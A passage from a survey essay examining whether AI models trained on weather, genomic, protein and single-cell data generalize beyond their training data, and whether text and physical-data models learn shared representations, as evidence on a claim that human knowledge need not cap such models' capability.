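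In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from a real storm instead. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves physical equations and corrects the result with a neural network. Like Vonich and Hakim, they adjusted the starting state step by step, but they aimed for a deep storm near where Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in 2012 rather than the weather that actually followed. Hurricane Fiona went north to Canada in 2022, but in their simulation it swung west towards the American coast with a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy.

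The method gives no probability for such a storm. When the team made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting state, none produced anything close to it. The search also assumes the model responds correctly to unusual starting states. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

**Rare-event sampling** estimates how often extremes occur by concentrating a physics-based model's computing time on them. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) run 400 simulations side by side. At intervals, a fast AI model forecasts where each is heading. The algorithm copies those on course for a heatwave and stops many of the others. It corrects for the copying when it calculates the final probability, so a simulation copied ten times counts a tenth as much.

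With 400 simulations, the team correctly estimated heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years in the simulated climate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of simulations was accurate only for events no rarer than about once in 50 years. The AI model alone, trained on 100 simulated years, got the frequencies wrong even for events that occur every decade or so. It still identified the more promising simulations, which is all the method requires. The results describe the real climate only if the physics-based model produces realistic extremes, which the experiment didn't test.

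**Extreme value statistics.** Statisticians can fit a curve to the largest values on record and extend it to larger ones, assuming that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest adapting such methods for AI models. In the experiment by Lancelin and colleagues, the range of estimates from curve fitting included the right answer but was up to four times as wide as the range from AI-guided sampling. Curve fitting also provided no simulated heatwaves to study.

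**Hybrids with physics.** For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather to forecast the large-scale weather and a regional physics-based model to forecast the local rain. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, this gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale weather came from a conventional global model. The approach assumes that the large-scale pattern is similar enough to the AI model's training data, even when the rain it causes is not. Researchers could also build physical constraints into a network, but that might not be enough. In the cyclone experiment, networks trained with and without strong storms violated the wind balance about equally, so the violation doesn't explain why only one group failed.

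Simulated storms, guided sampling and hybrid models all depend on equations that people wrote. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". This dependence weakens step 4 of the escape argument, which holds that human knowledge doesn't limit a predictor trained on physical data. For events missing from the record, using that knowledge is currently one of the main ways to extend what the predictor can do.

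## Genome, protein and cell models outside their training data

Nobody has equations for what a mutation does to an animal, as forecasters do for a hurricane. Biologists instead have genomes, the results of a very long series of trials. Every living organism descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so its genome consists mostly of sequences that worked, or at least didn't fail badly. A model that predicts such sequences learns which changes were compatible with survival and reproduction. The reasons lie in how molecules fold, bind and react, which the sequences don't directly record.

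### Evolution as a data source

Natural selection filters sequences before any person collects them, and a standard result in population genetics shows how strong the filter is. Take two versions of a gene, a and b, in organisms that carry one copy of each gene, and suppose that mutation turns a into b as often as b into a. In a population of constant size N, the long-run odds of finding b rather than a are

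P(b) / P(a) ≈ e^(−2Ns)

where s is the fraction by which b reduces the number of offspring. If N is 100,000 and b costs its carriers 0.01% of their offspring, the odds are about one in 500 million. If b is fatal, they are zero. A database with one genome per species would almost certainly lack b in both cases, so a model could fit it perfectly without learning which mutation kills and which does almost nothing.

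Because species share ancestors, their genomes provide less independent evidence than the number of sequences suggests. Human and chimpanzee genomes match at about 99% of the positions that line up, mainly because the two species separated recently, not because a change at each position would be harmful. A match between a human and a yeast is much better evidence that the position matters, since their lineages have been diverging for about a billion years. The uneven choice of species in the databases, described earlier, adds to the problem.

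### Scoring a mutation

A sequence model can score a mutation without any further training. *In silico prediction of variant effects*, a review of methods for plant breeding, gives the usual score, a log-likelihood ratio:

score = log₂ [P(new base) / P(usual base)]

Researchers hide one position, and the model gives each base a probability based on the surrounding sequence. If the usual base is A and the model gives A 0.90, G 0.08, C 0.015 and T 0.005, a change to G scores −3.5 bits and a change to T scores −7.5. The change to T is therefore more likely to be harmful. Evo 2 reads DNA in one direction, and a mutation also affects its predictions for the bases that follow, so researchers compare the probability of a whole stretch of DNA with and without the mutation.

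According to *The DNA dialect*, a guide to genome models, these probabilities can represent how likely each version is to occur in a healthy population, which is related to disease risk but not the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested Evo 2 on ACVRL1, a gene in which mutations can cause an inherited blood vessel disorder. Across all pairs of one harmful and one harmless variant, Evo 2 gave the harmful one the worse score 79.7% of the time. The uncertainty is large (66% to 92%) because only 13 of the 309 variants were in the harmless group.

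On 39 variants that several methods could score, Evo 2 reached 70.8%, compared with 93.5% for Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense. AlphaMissense uses related sequences and information about protein structure, and its training included variants common in humans and other primates. It covers only amino-acid changes in human proteins, whereas Evo 2 can score any change in DNA. The result for one gene is consistent with *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* (2026), which concludes that genome models without further training often do worse than methods that compare species directly, especially on variants that are rare or matter only in certain cell types.

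### Predicting proteins together with other molecules

The best-known successes of biological models are in protein structure. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may be harmless only after a matching change in the other. The two positions then vary together across thousands of related sequences. AlphaFold 2 used this pattern, called coevolution, to predict the shapes of single proteins. The ESM family of models, which began at Meta, learns from large numbers of separate sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released the latest versions in May 2026, including a structure predictor called ESMFold2.

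AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, is a co-folding model, meaning that it predicts the structure of a protein together with other molecules. Drug developers mainly want to know how a ligand, a small molecule that binds to a protein, sits in the protein's binding pocket. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) gives AlphaFold 3's success rate on PoseBusters, a common test set, as 80.5%, or 93.2% when researchers specify the pocket. AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that searches for a good fit using an approximate energy formula, reaches about 60% with the pocket specified.

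Those figures say little about unfamiliar molecules. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 87% of the PoseBusters complexes closely resembled something in the training data. They built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much this matters. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems published after 30 September 2021, when the training data of the four models they tested ended. They compared each system with the training examples using

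similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap

Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that a training example also contains. Ligand overlap measures how closely the two ligands coincide in shape and chemical features. A training example with 80% pocket coverage and 50% ligand overlap has a similarity of 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position, about the width of a small atom, and its contacts with the protein were mostly right.

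All four models, including AlphaFold 3, became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. The ligand's position was usually the unfamiliar part. Even at similarities of 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the closest training example. At high similarity, a crude method that copied the ligand's position from that example did almost as well as AlphaFold 3, at least when only distance was scored.

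Biohub's developers state that ESMFold2 meets or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on this benchmark. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026), an independent test, supports them for the hardest cases, with similarities of 0 to 20, but both models did poorly there. AlphaFold 3 had a success rate of 28.9% and ESMFold2 27.8%, a difference of one ligand out of 90. On FoldBench, a broader benchmark, AlphaFold 3 scored 61.2% for ligands and ESMFold2 scored 64.3%.

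The positions of new ligands are easier to predict when researchers have already studied the pocket in detail. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that co-folding predicted ligand positions in Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein, better than conventional docking. The reviewers noted, however, that co-folding missed rare changes in the protein's shape.

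The models' confidence scores are a poor guide to when such failures happen. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) tested seven co-folding models, comparing 25 predictions for each complex. The prediction with the highest confidence was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random. Agreement among the 25 predictions separated successes from failures better than either the confidence score or similarity to the training data, although a model's predictions can agree and still be wrong.

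### A model that doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy

Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, accepts that AlphaFold 3 struggles with unfamiliar structures. In February 2026, it announced a successor, IsoDDE, that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* (2026) gives the technical report's figures as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. The company also reports correct predictions for pockets that open only when a ligand binds.

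This result is the strongest evidence that poor performance on new ligands isn't a permanent limit of learning from structures. The reason for the improvement is unclear because Isomorphic hasn't published its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University says the result suggests something "pretty novel". Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda notes that Isomorphic had tried to obtain private structures from other companies. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is seeing gains with public data.

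The meaning of the 50% depends on where IsoDDE's training data came from. Runs N' Poses measures similarity to public structures, so a complex in the hardest group could still resemble something in a private collection. If IsoDDE trained on such a collection, part of its advantage might come from familiar examples. Otherwise, the result shows much better generalization from essentially the same data.

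### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Changing the protein is another way to create a case that isn't in the training data. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and asked four co-folding models to predict the complex again. They also simulated the altered complexes with a physics-based method to check whether ATP should stay in place:

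| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | ATP in the pocket |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP in the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |

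The glycine version is a weak test because the simulation suggests that ATP can still bind to it. The other two provide stronger evidence against the models. The team repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. When AlphaFold 3 had predicted the original complex correctly, it kept the ligand in the same position more than half the time after each type of change.

Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its binding pocket. Chai-1, another co-folding model, moved it out after the first methyl group, which they treat as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time and the sharp drop came with the second, so moving the ligand isn't always a sign of better physics.

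Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' inputs explain much of the failure. Most co-folding models receive related sequences along with the protein, and a search for these will probably return the same ones even after 11 changes to the protein. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chai-1 also left ATP in the altered pockets, and *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* (2025) found that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on related sequences but Chai-1 doesn't.

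The training data may be another cause. An experimental structure of a protein with its ligand exists only if the two bound, so the data show where ligands bind but include almost no pairs that don't. The models then have to place the ligand somewhere, even when it wouldn't bind. The experiment shows that a predicted position is poor evidence of binding. It is less clear that the models have learned no physics, since AlphaFold 3 and another model, Boltz-1, partly moved the ligand when the researchers replaced ATP's negative charges with three positive ones.

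### Proteins with two folds

Most structure models learn to match a sequence with one shape, but in some proteins part of the chain can refold into a different structure. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 and 3 on such proteins. Their more than 280,000 predictions included both folds for 35% of the proteins that were probably in the training data. A similar effort succeeded for one of seven proteins outside the training data. They concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures.

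A test from November 2026 gives a less one-sided result. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) measured how much probability Boltz-2 gives to each shape of a protein. Hasyim made small changes to the random noise from which the model builds a structure. The method steered the search towards rare outcomes and then corrected the probabilities, as in the rare-event sampling of heatwaves.

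In nature, the probabilities of two shapes depend on the difference in their free energy:

ΔF = kT ln(p₁ / p₂)

Chignolin, a tiny designed protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, so its folded and unfolded forms differ in energy by only 0.2 kT. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion. Boltz-2 predicts the main shape correctly but gives the unfolded form a probability of 0.0025%, which implies a difference of 10.6 kT and therefore a far too stable protein.

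EF-Tu, which brings amino acids to the machinery that builds bacterial proteins, has a segment that changes from a helix to a hairpin as the whole protein opens. Experiments find the open form when EF-Tu carries GDP, a small molecule that marks the end of its working cycle, but the model Boltz-2 gives that form a probability of 0.0009%. A standard physics-based formula gives the open form a slightly higher energy than the others, but the difference is smaller than the variation within a single form, so it doesn't explain the low probability.

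For EF-Tu without any partner molecule, however, the model also produced a half-open form that doesn't occur in its training data. One energy formula had a minimum at this shape, while a second showed only a change in slope there. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned physics and memorised structures. That is a fair reading, though the support for the half-open form comes from calculations and nobody has observed it. Structure databases record which shape formed a crystal but not how often each shape occurs, so a model trained mainly on them has little information about those probabilities.

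### Cells after a change to a gene

Cell models such as scGPT and Geneformer train on gene activity in millions of single cells, most of which nobody has altered. Developers hoped the models would predict the effects of a perturbation, an experiment in which a researcher switches a gene off or makes it more active. To simulate switching a gene off, users can set its activity to zero in the input and see how the predicted activity of other genes changes.

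Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models, five of them large pretrained ones, with very simple predictions. For two genes changed together, one baseline just adds the separate effects:

prediction for A and B = A alone + B alone − untreated

If another gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after a change to A and 4 after a change to B, the prediction for both changes together is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. This formula can't represent any interaction between A and B. None of the seven models beat the baselines, whether one gene was changed or two.

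Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, also reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the leading models. *Systema* (2025) used ten datasets to test an even simpler baseline, the average of all the perturbed cells regardless of which gene the researchers changed. This baseline performed about as well as three established methods. Different perturbations cause many of the same responses in cells, so a model can score well without predicting anything specific to one gene.

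Developers have responded by training on a different kind of data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) describes a model trained directly on perturbation experiments. The paper reports that the model beats several earlier methods on experiments it hasn't seen. The simplest baseline predicted no change after a perturbation, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do against a baseline that predicts the average of perturbed cells.

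The 2026 results haven't settled the matter. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April, notes that the large models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, but says "the jury is still out". In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets. The task was to predict how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. Existing examples help more with this than with predicting the effect of an untested gene.

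More data from unaltered cells may not solve the problem. Two genes may be active together because the first controls the second or because a third gene controls both. The activity data can look the same in both cases, but switching off the first gene affects the second only if the first controls it.

### Related examples, leakage and missing physics

Leakage, where test cases closely resemble training cases, explains why some models looked more general than they were, but not why they fail once researchers remove it. Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar cases in Runs N' Poses are simply harder. They gave a conventional docking program the exact shape that each protein has when its ligand is bound. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the physics of the unfamiliar cases is no more difficult. Nobody has that exact shape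 for a new complex, though, and when the program used shapes predicted by AlphaFold 3, it also did worse on unfamiliar cases.

Adding some physics hasn't removed the dependence on familiar examples. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, uses physics-inspired terms to steer its predictions away from overlapping atoms and mirror-image molecules. This fixed most of those errors, but the share of ligands placed correctly didn't change. Ruling out physically impossible positions leaves many possible ones, and the model still has to predict which is right.

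The number of related examples has a clearer effect. Co-folding models did somewhat better on ligands with more than 100 closely related ligands in the training data, such as the building blocks of DNA and proteins. These ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity. But Boltz-2, which trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1, was no better at a given level of similarity. The extra structures mainly made some previously unfamiliar cases similar to the training data.

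Jang and colleagues found a similar limit when they combined the internal representations of four co-folding models, including Protenix. This raised Protenix's success rate from 47.7% to 61.8% for antibodies and their targets. On the least familiar ligands, the rate rose only from 21.1% to 25.6%, still below AlphaFold 3 alone. The models were trained on much the same public structures, so their training data probably lacked many of the same examples.

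Coevolution helps explain why predicting a protein's shape went so much better than predicting how it binds a new drug. AlphaFold 2 worked well even on proteins unlike any with a known structure, provided databases contained many related sequences. It did worse on proteins with few known relatives. Protein sequences carry evidence of enormous numbers of evolutionary changes, but there is no such evolutionary record for newly invented drug molecules.

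The capability of these models is therefore limited by how well their data cover the case in question, even if human knowledge doesn't limit it, as step 4 of the escape argument claims. Škrinjar and colleagues recommend more varied data and physics-based terms, and suggest that drug companies share their unpublished structures. The OpenBind consortium plans to determine new structures on a large scale, which would help show how much varied examples can improve the models without additional physics.

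## What models of text and models of measurements share

The models in the previous section did worse on molecules unlike those in their training data. Pixels and sound waves are even less like the writing a language model learns from, yet in 2023 a language model compressed images and speech better than file formats designed for them. The escape argument depends on models learning different things from text and physical data, but results like this suggest that they learn some of the same things from both.

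### Compressing images and speech with a text model

A model that predicts records well can also compress them. The usual method, arithmetic coding, gives each possible record a section of the line from 0 to 1 whose width equals the record's probability under the model. The compressed file is a binary fraction inside that section. Its length in bits is about equal to the model's loss on the record.

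Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this method to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text. They cut greyscale photographs and audiobook recordings into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed about a gigabyte of each. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
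| Standard format (PNG for images, FLAC for audio) | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Transformer trained only on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 215.8% | 228.2% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%. All these percentages exclude the model's size. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the method saves no space on a single gigabyte of data.

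The small Wikipedia model more than doubled the size of the files, so training on text isn't enough by itself. Delétang and colleagues credit the larger models' success to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without changing its weights. In a version of Chinchilla with a billion weights, compression improved over the course of each piece, which fits this explanation. If they are right, the text mainly taught the model how to continue patterns in general, rather than facts about photographs.

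*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (March 2026) retested audio compression with Llama 2 and found that FLAC did better on nearly every dataset. For example, FLAC reduced 8-bit recordings of birds to about a sixth of their size, while Llama 2 reduced them only to about a quarter. Llama 2 had beaten FLAC in the original test, so the change of model doesn't explain the reversal. Llama 2's clearest win in the retest was on spoken digits, which are speech, like the audiobooks in the original test. The 2023 result may therefore be weak evidence about sound in general.

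### Forecasting numbers written as text

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote series of measurements as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and Llama 2 continue them. They sampled about 20 continuations and used the median at each step as the forecast. On three collections of datasets, the language models had the lowest or second-lowest average error, even though the competing methods had trained on the series they were forecasting.

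The team attributes this result to language models' bias toward simple, repetitive continuations, which suit data with seasonal cycles. GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-3, partly because it splits numbers into awkward chunks. Many of the series record human activity, such as wine sales, so they are an imperfect test of transfer to physical data.

Developers have since built forecasting models trained on thousands of numerical series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of them beat every statistical and neural baseline it lists on a common benchmark. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites other comparisons in which such models did no better than networks carefully tuned for one task, and worse than statistical methods on irregular series. *In-Context and Few-Shots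 Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini forecast well without examples, but describes the specialised models as more promising.

General language models are still the best at some kinds of forecasting. *WhatIf-Bench* (October 2026) tested forecasts in which the future values of a related quantity are known, such as a price that a shop has already set. Leading language models were the best forecasters in the comparison, including when the known values were unlike any in the series so far. This may be because people have written a lot about what happens when prices change. If so, the result is evidence for the value of human knowledge more than for any similarity between text and measurements.

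### Learning brackets before language

Transfer in the other direction starts with data that have no human meaning. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers on sequences from simple algorithms. Some sequences were nested brackets, such as ([])<>, and others came from sorting lists, removing duplicates or running a cellular automaton.

They then trained small two-layer networks on other tasks. In one, the network received 30 pairs of symbols, then one symbol from a pair, and had to output its partner. Accuracy was about 10% without the earlier training and 98% after training on brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the matching opening one, possibly many positions back, so the two tasks probably need a similar skill. When the team shuffled the symbols within the training sequences, the benefit disappeared.

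Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, also benefited. After about two million tokens of algorithmic data, a model needed only 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same loss. The figure was 67% for computer code and, after about ten million tokens, 86% for mathematics problems. Between the two stages, the team replaced the vectors for individual symbols with random ones, so the models kept a way of processing sequences but nothing about the symbols themselves.

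The benefit of earlier training depends on the task. Small networks first trained to remove duplicates were 45% accurate at adding numbers written backwards, compared with 76% for networks with no earlier training.

Brackets also help with images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 1% of a vision model's training budget on brackets, which raised its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 77.5% to 79.2%. They estimate that this was worth as much as 28% of the photographs. The same number of artificial fractal images raised accuracy only to 78.1%. However, setting the starting weights to imitate a pattern common in trained networks raised it to 78.7% with no extra data, so a better starting point alone can provide about 70% of the gain from brackets.

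These experiments show that models can learn skills from structure without human meaning, and that these skills help with both writing and photographs. The experiments are less informative about physical data, because people wrote the algorithms and neither team started with measurements. The algorithmic data also contained no facts about the world, so the models still had to learn those from text or images.

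### The platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Text and images correspond to the shadows, and the world they record corresponds to the objects.

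The numbers in two networks' lists don't correspond, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score for two models is

average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where A(i) and B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, and k is 10. Identical neighbours give a score of 1, and unrelated models score about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. On average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched.

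The paper also offers a mathematical argument for convergence. It imagines a world of separate events in which each kind of data gives every event its own unique record. For certain learners, the best possible similarity between two records a and b is then, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur close together than they would by chance. If each occurs in 1% of time windows and both occur in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, which is a PMI of 5.6 bits. In the imagined world, PMI is the same for words and pictures, so ideal models of either would have the same representation.

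Real data don't meet this condition. Broken mirrors and bad luck appear together far more often in text than in the world. Huh and colleagues accept that a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. They suggest that when data differ in these ways, models will agree only as far as the data share information.

### Models of molecules and materials

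Chemistry comes closer to that condition. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, including ones for molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others receive a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. In the main dataset of small molecules, the string almost determines the shape, because every molecule is close to its lowest-energy form.

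The representations of specialised string models and three-dimensional models were more alike than those of language and vision models are. Three general language models, given the strings, matched the three-dimensional models about as closely as the specialised string models did. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations closer to the best model's. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

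Shared training data may explain part of the trend. Nearly all the materials models trained on at least one of the same three datasets. The best model trained on the dataset used for the test, so another model that did the same would be both more accurate on the test and more similar to the best model. But similarity also rose with size within model families trained on the same data, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.

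The energies in those datasets come from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, not measurements. The models could therefore be converging on the approximation, including its errors.

Models can also have similar representations and still be inaccurate. Almost all the materials models did badly on large molecules unlike their training data, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models all missed the same important features.

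### Disputes over the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that common methods exaggerate the similarity between large models. Some measures give unrelated models a positive score if their representations have many dimensions relative to the number of items compared. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two models with 30 layers each, this is the highest of 900 scores, and it can be high by chance.

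To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the calculation, and counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. The correlation between similarity and a language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a widely used measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

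*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then compared the links between models. After the same kind of correction, agreement still generally rose with model capacity, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

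Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether vision and language models agree closely even on which items are neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it because the collection has nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

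A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in such a large collection, so the two models have something in common. Agreement also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models also agreed less with vision models than the earlier trend predicted.

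### Other reasons for models to agree

The argument for a shared model of reality is that different models become more alike as they improve, and that the world they all describe best explains this. But many of the models are transformers, and similar designs may produce similar representations. On the unfamiliar molecules in the study by Edamadaka and colleagues, models with the same architecture resembled each other more than models with the same training data did.

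Models may also develop similar representations because of human choices about data and design. People tend to photograph and write about the same things, and Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising when the text and images both come from the internet. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

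A similarity score also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a way to determine this, researchers may mistake a shared accidental correlation for a shared reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the inference to a platonic reality. It argues that a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

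The evidence from text and images supports a weaker version of the escape argument's assumption. Models learn many of the same categories from both, so a model trained on physical data need not be wholly unfamiliar, but the details it learns can differ from those in text. Researchers could separate the influence of the world from that of human selection by comparing a language model with one trained on satellite readings of the atmosphere, but none of these studies does so. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that predict the results of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. A weather model might not converge with a language model even if the hypothesis is correct, because Huh and colleagues' argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks.

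## Whether the data source limits capability

According to step 4 of the escape argument, human knowledge doesn't limit the capability of a model trained on physical data. This would be an advantage over language models only if human knowledge limited theirs. Whether it does depends on what "limit" means, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 rule out one common answer.

### Limits on prediction, knowledge and performance

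A data source could impose three different ceilings:

| Ceiling | What sets it | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The irreducible loss, or entropy of the source given the input | More informative inputs |
| Knowledge | What the training records reveal about the world | New records |
| Performance | What the model can do in use | Further training, tools, more computing time |

The ceiling on knowledge follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some part of the world, X the training data and M the finished model. If the model learns about W only through X, then

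I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If nobody measured the temperature of a valley in 1940 and no surviving record is related to it, no amount of training can recover it. The theorem applies equally to text and satellite readings.

The limit that text places on a model's capability is higher than any one author's knowledge. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had connected the two findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support. A model trained on both sets of papers could make the same connection.

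The inequality also does not limit calculation. The standard axioms of mathematics fit on about a page and already determine which theorems follow from them, so a proof adds no information in this sense, even if it takes centuries to find. A model could learn the axioms from a textbook and still become better at mathematics than any textbook author.

### Predicting text and writing it

One argument for a human ceiling is that language models learn to imitate people, so they can't become more capable than those people. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the page could multiply two primes, such as 53 and 61, to get 3,233. A model that reads from left to right reaches 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

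A computer can multiply two 1,024-bit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. If a text gives the product before the primes, a model that can't factor it has a loss of about 1,000 bits on the first prime, while one that can has a loss near zero. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to learn to factor such numbers, but he argues that training continues to reward improvement after the model matches the writer's ability. This happened in the experiments where Finzi and colleagues hid part of the input. A less artificial example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the author only had to report what happened but the model has to predict it.

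Much of the criticism under the post concerns its claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter objects that being human has no top score either, since more intelligent people do better at it. They accept that the training task is prediction but doubt that this makes the finished model a predictor. Others discuss whether one can infer much from the lowest possible loss about what a particular network will achieve. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that his argument depends only on the narrower claim that training still rewards better prediction beyond human ability.

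That narrower claim is right, but it concerns only the limit on how well a model can predict. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token of web text. Those models were far below human level at most other tasks, so predicting text better than people do doesn't by itself make a model better than people at other tasks.

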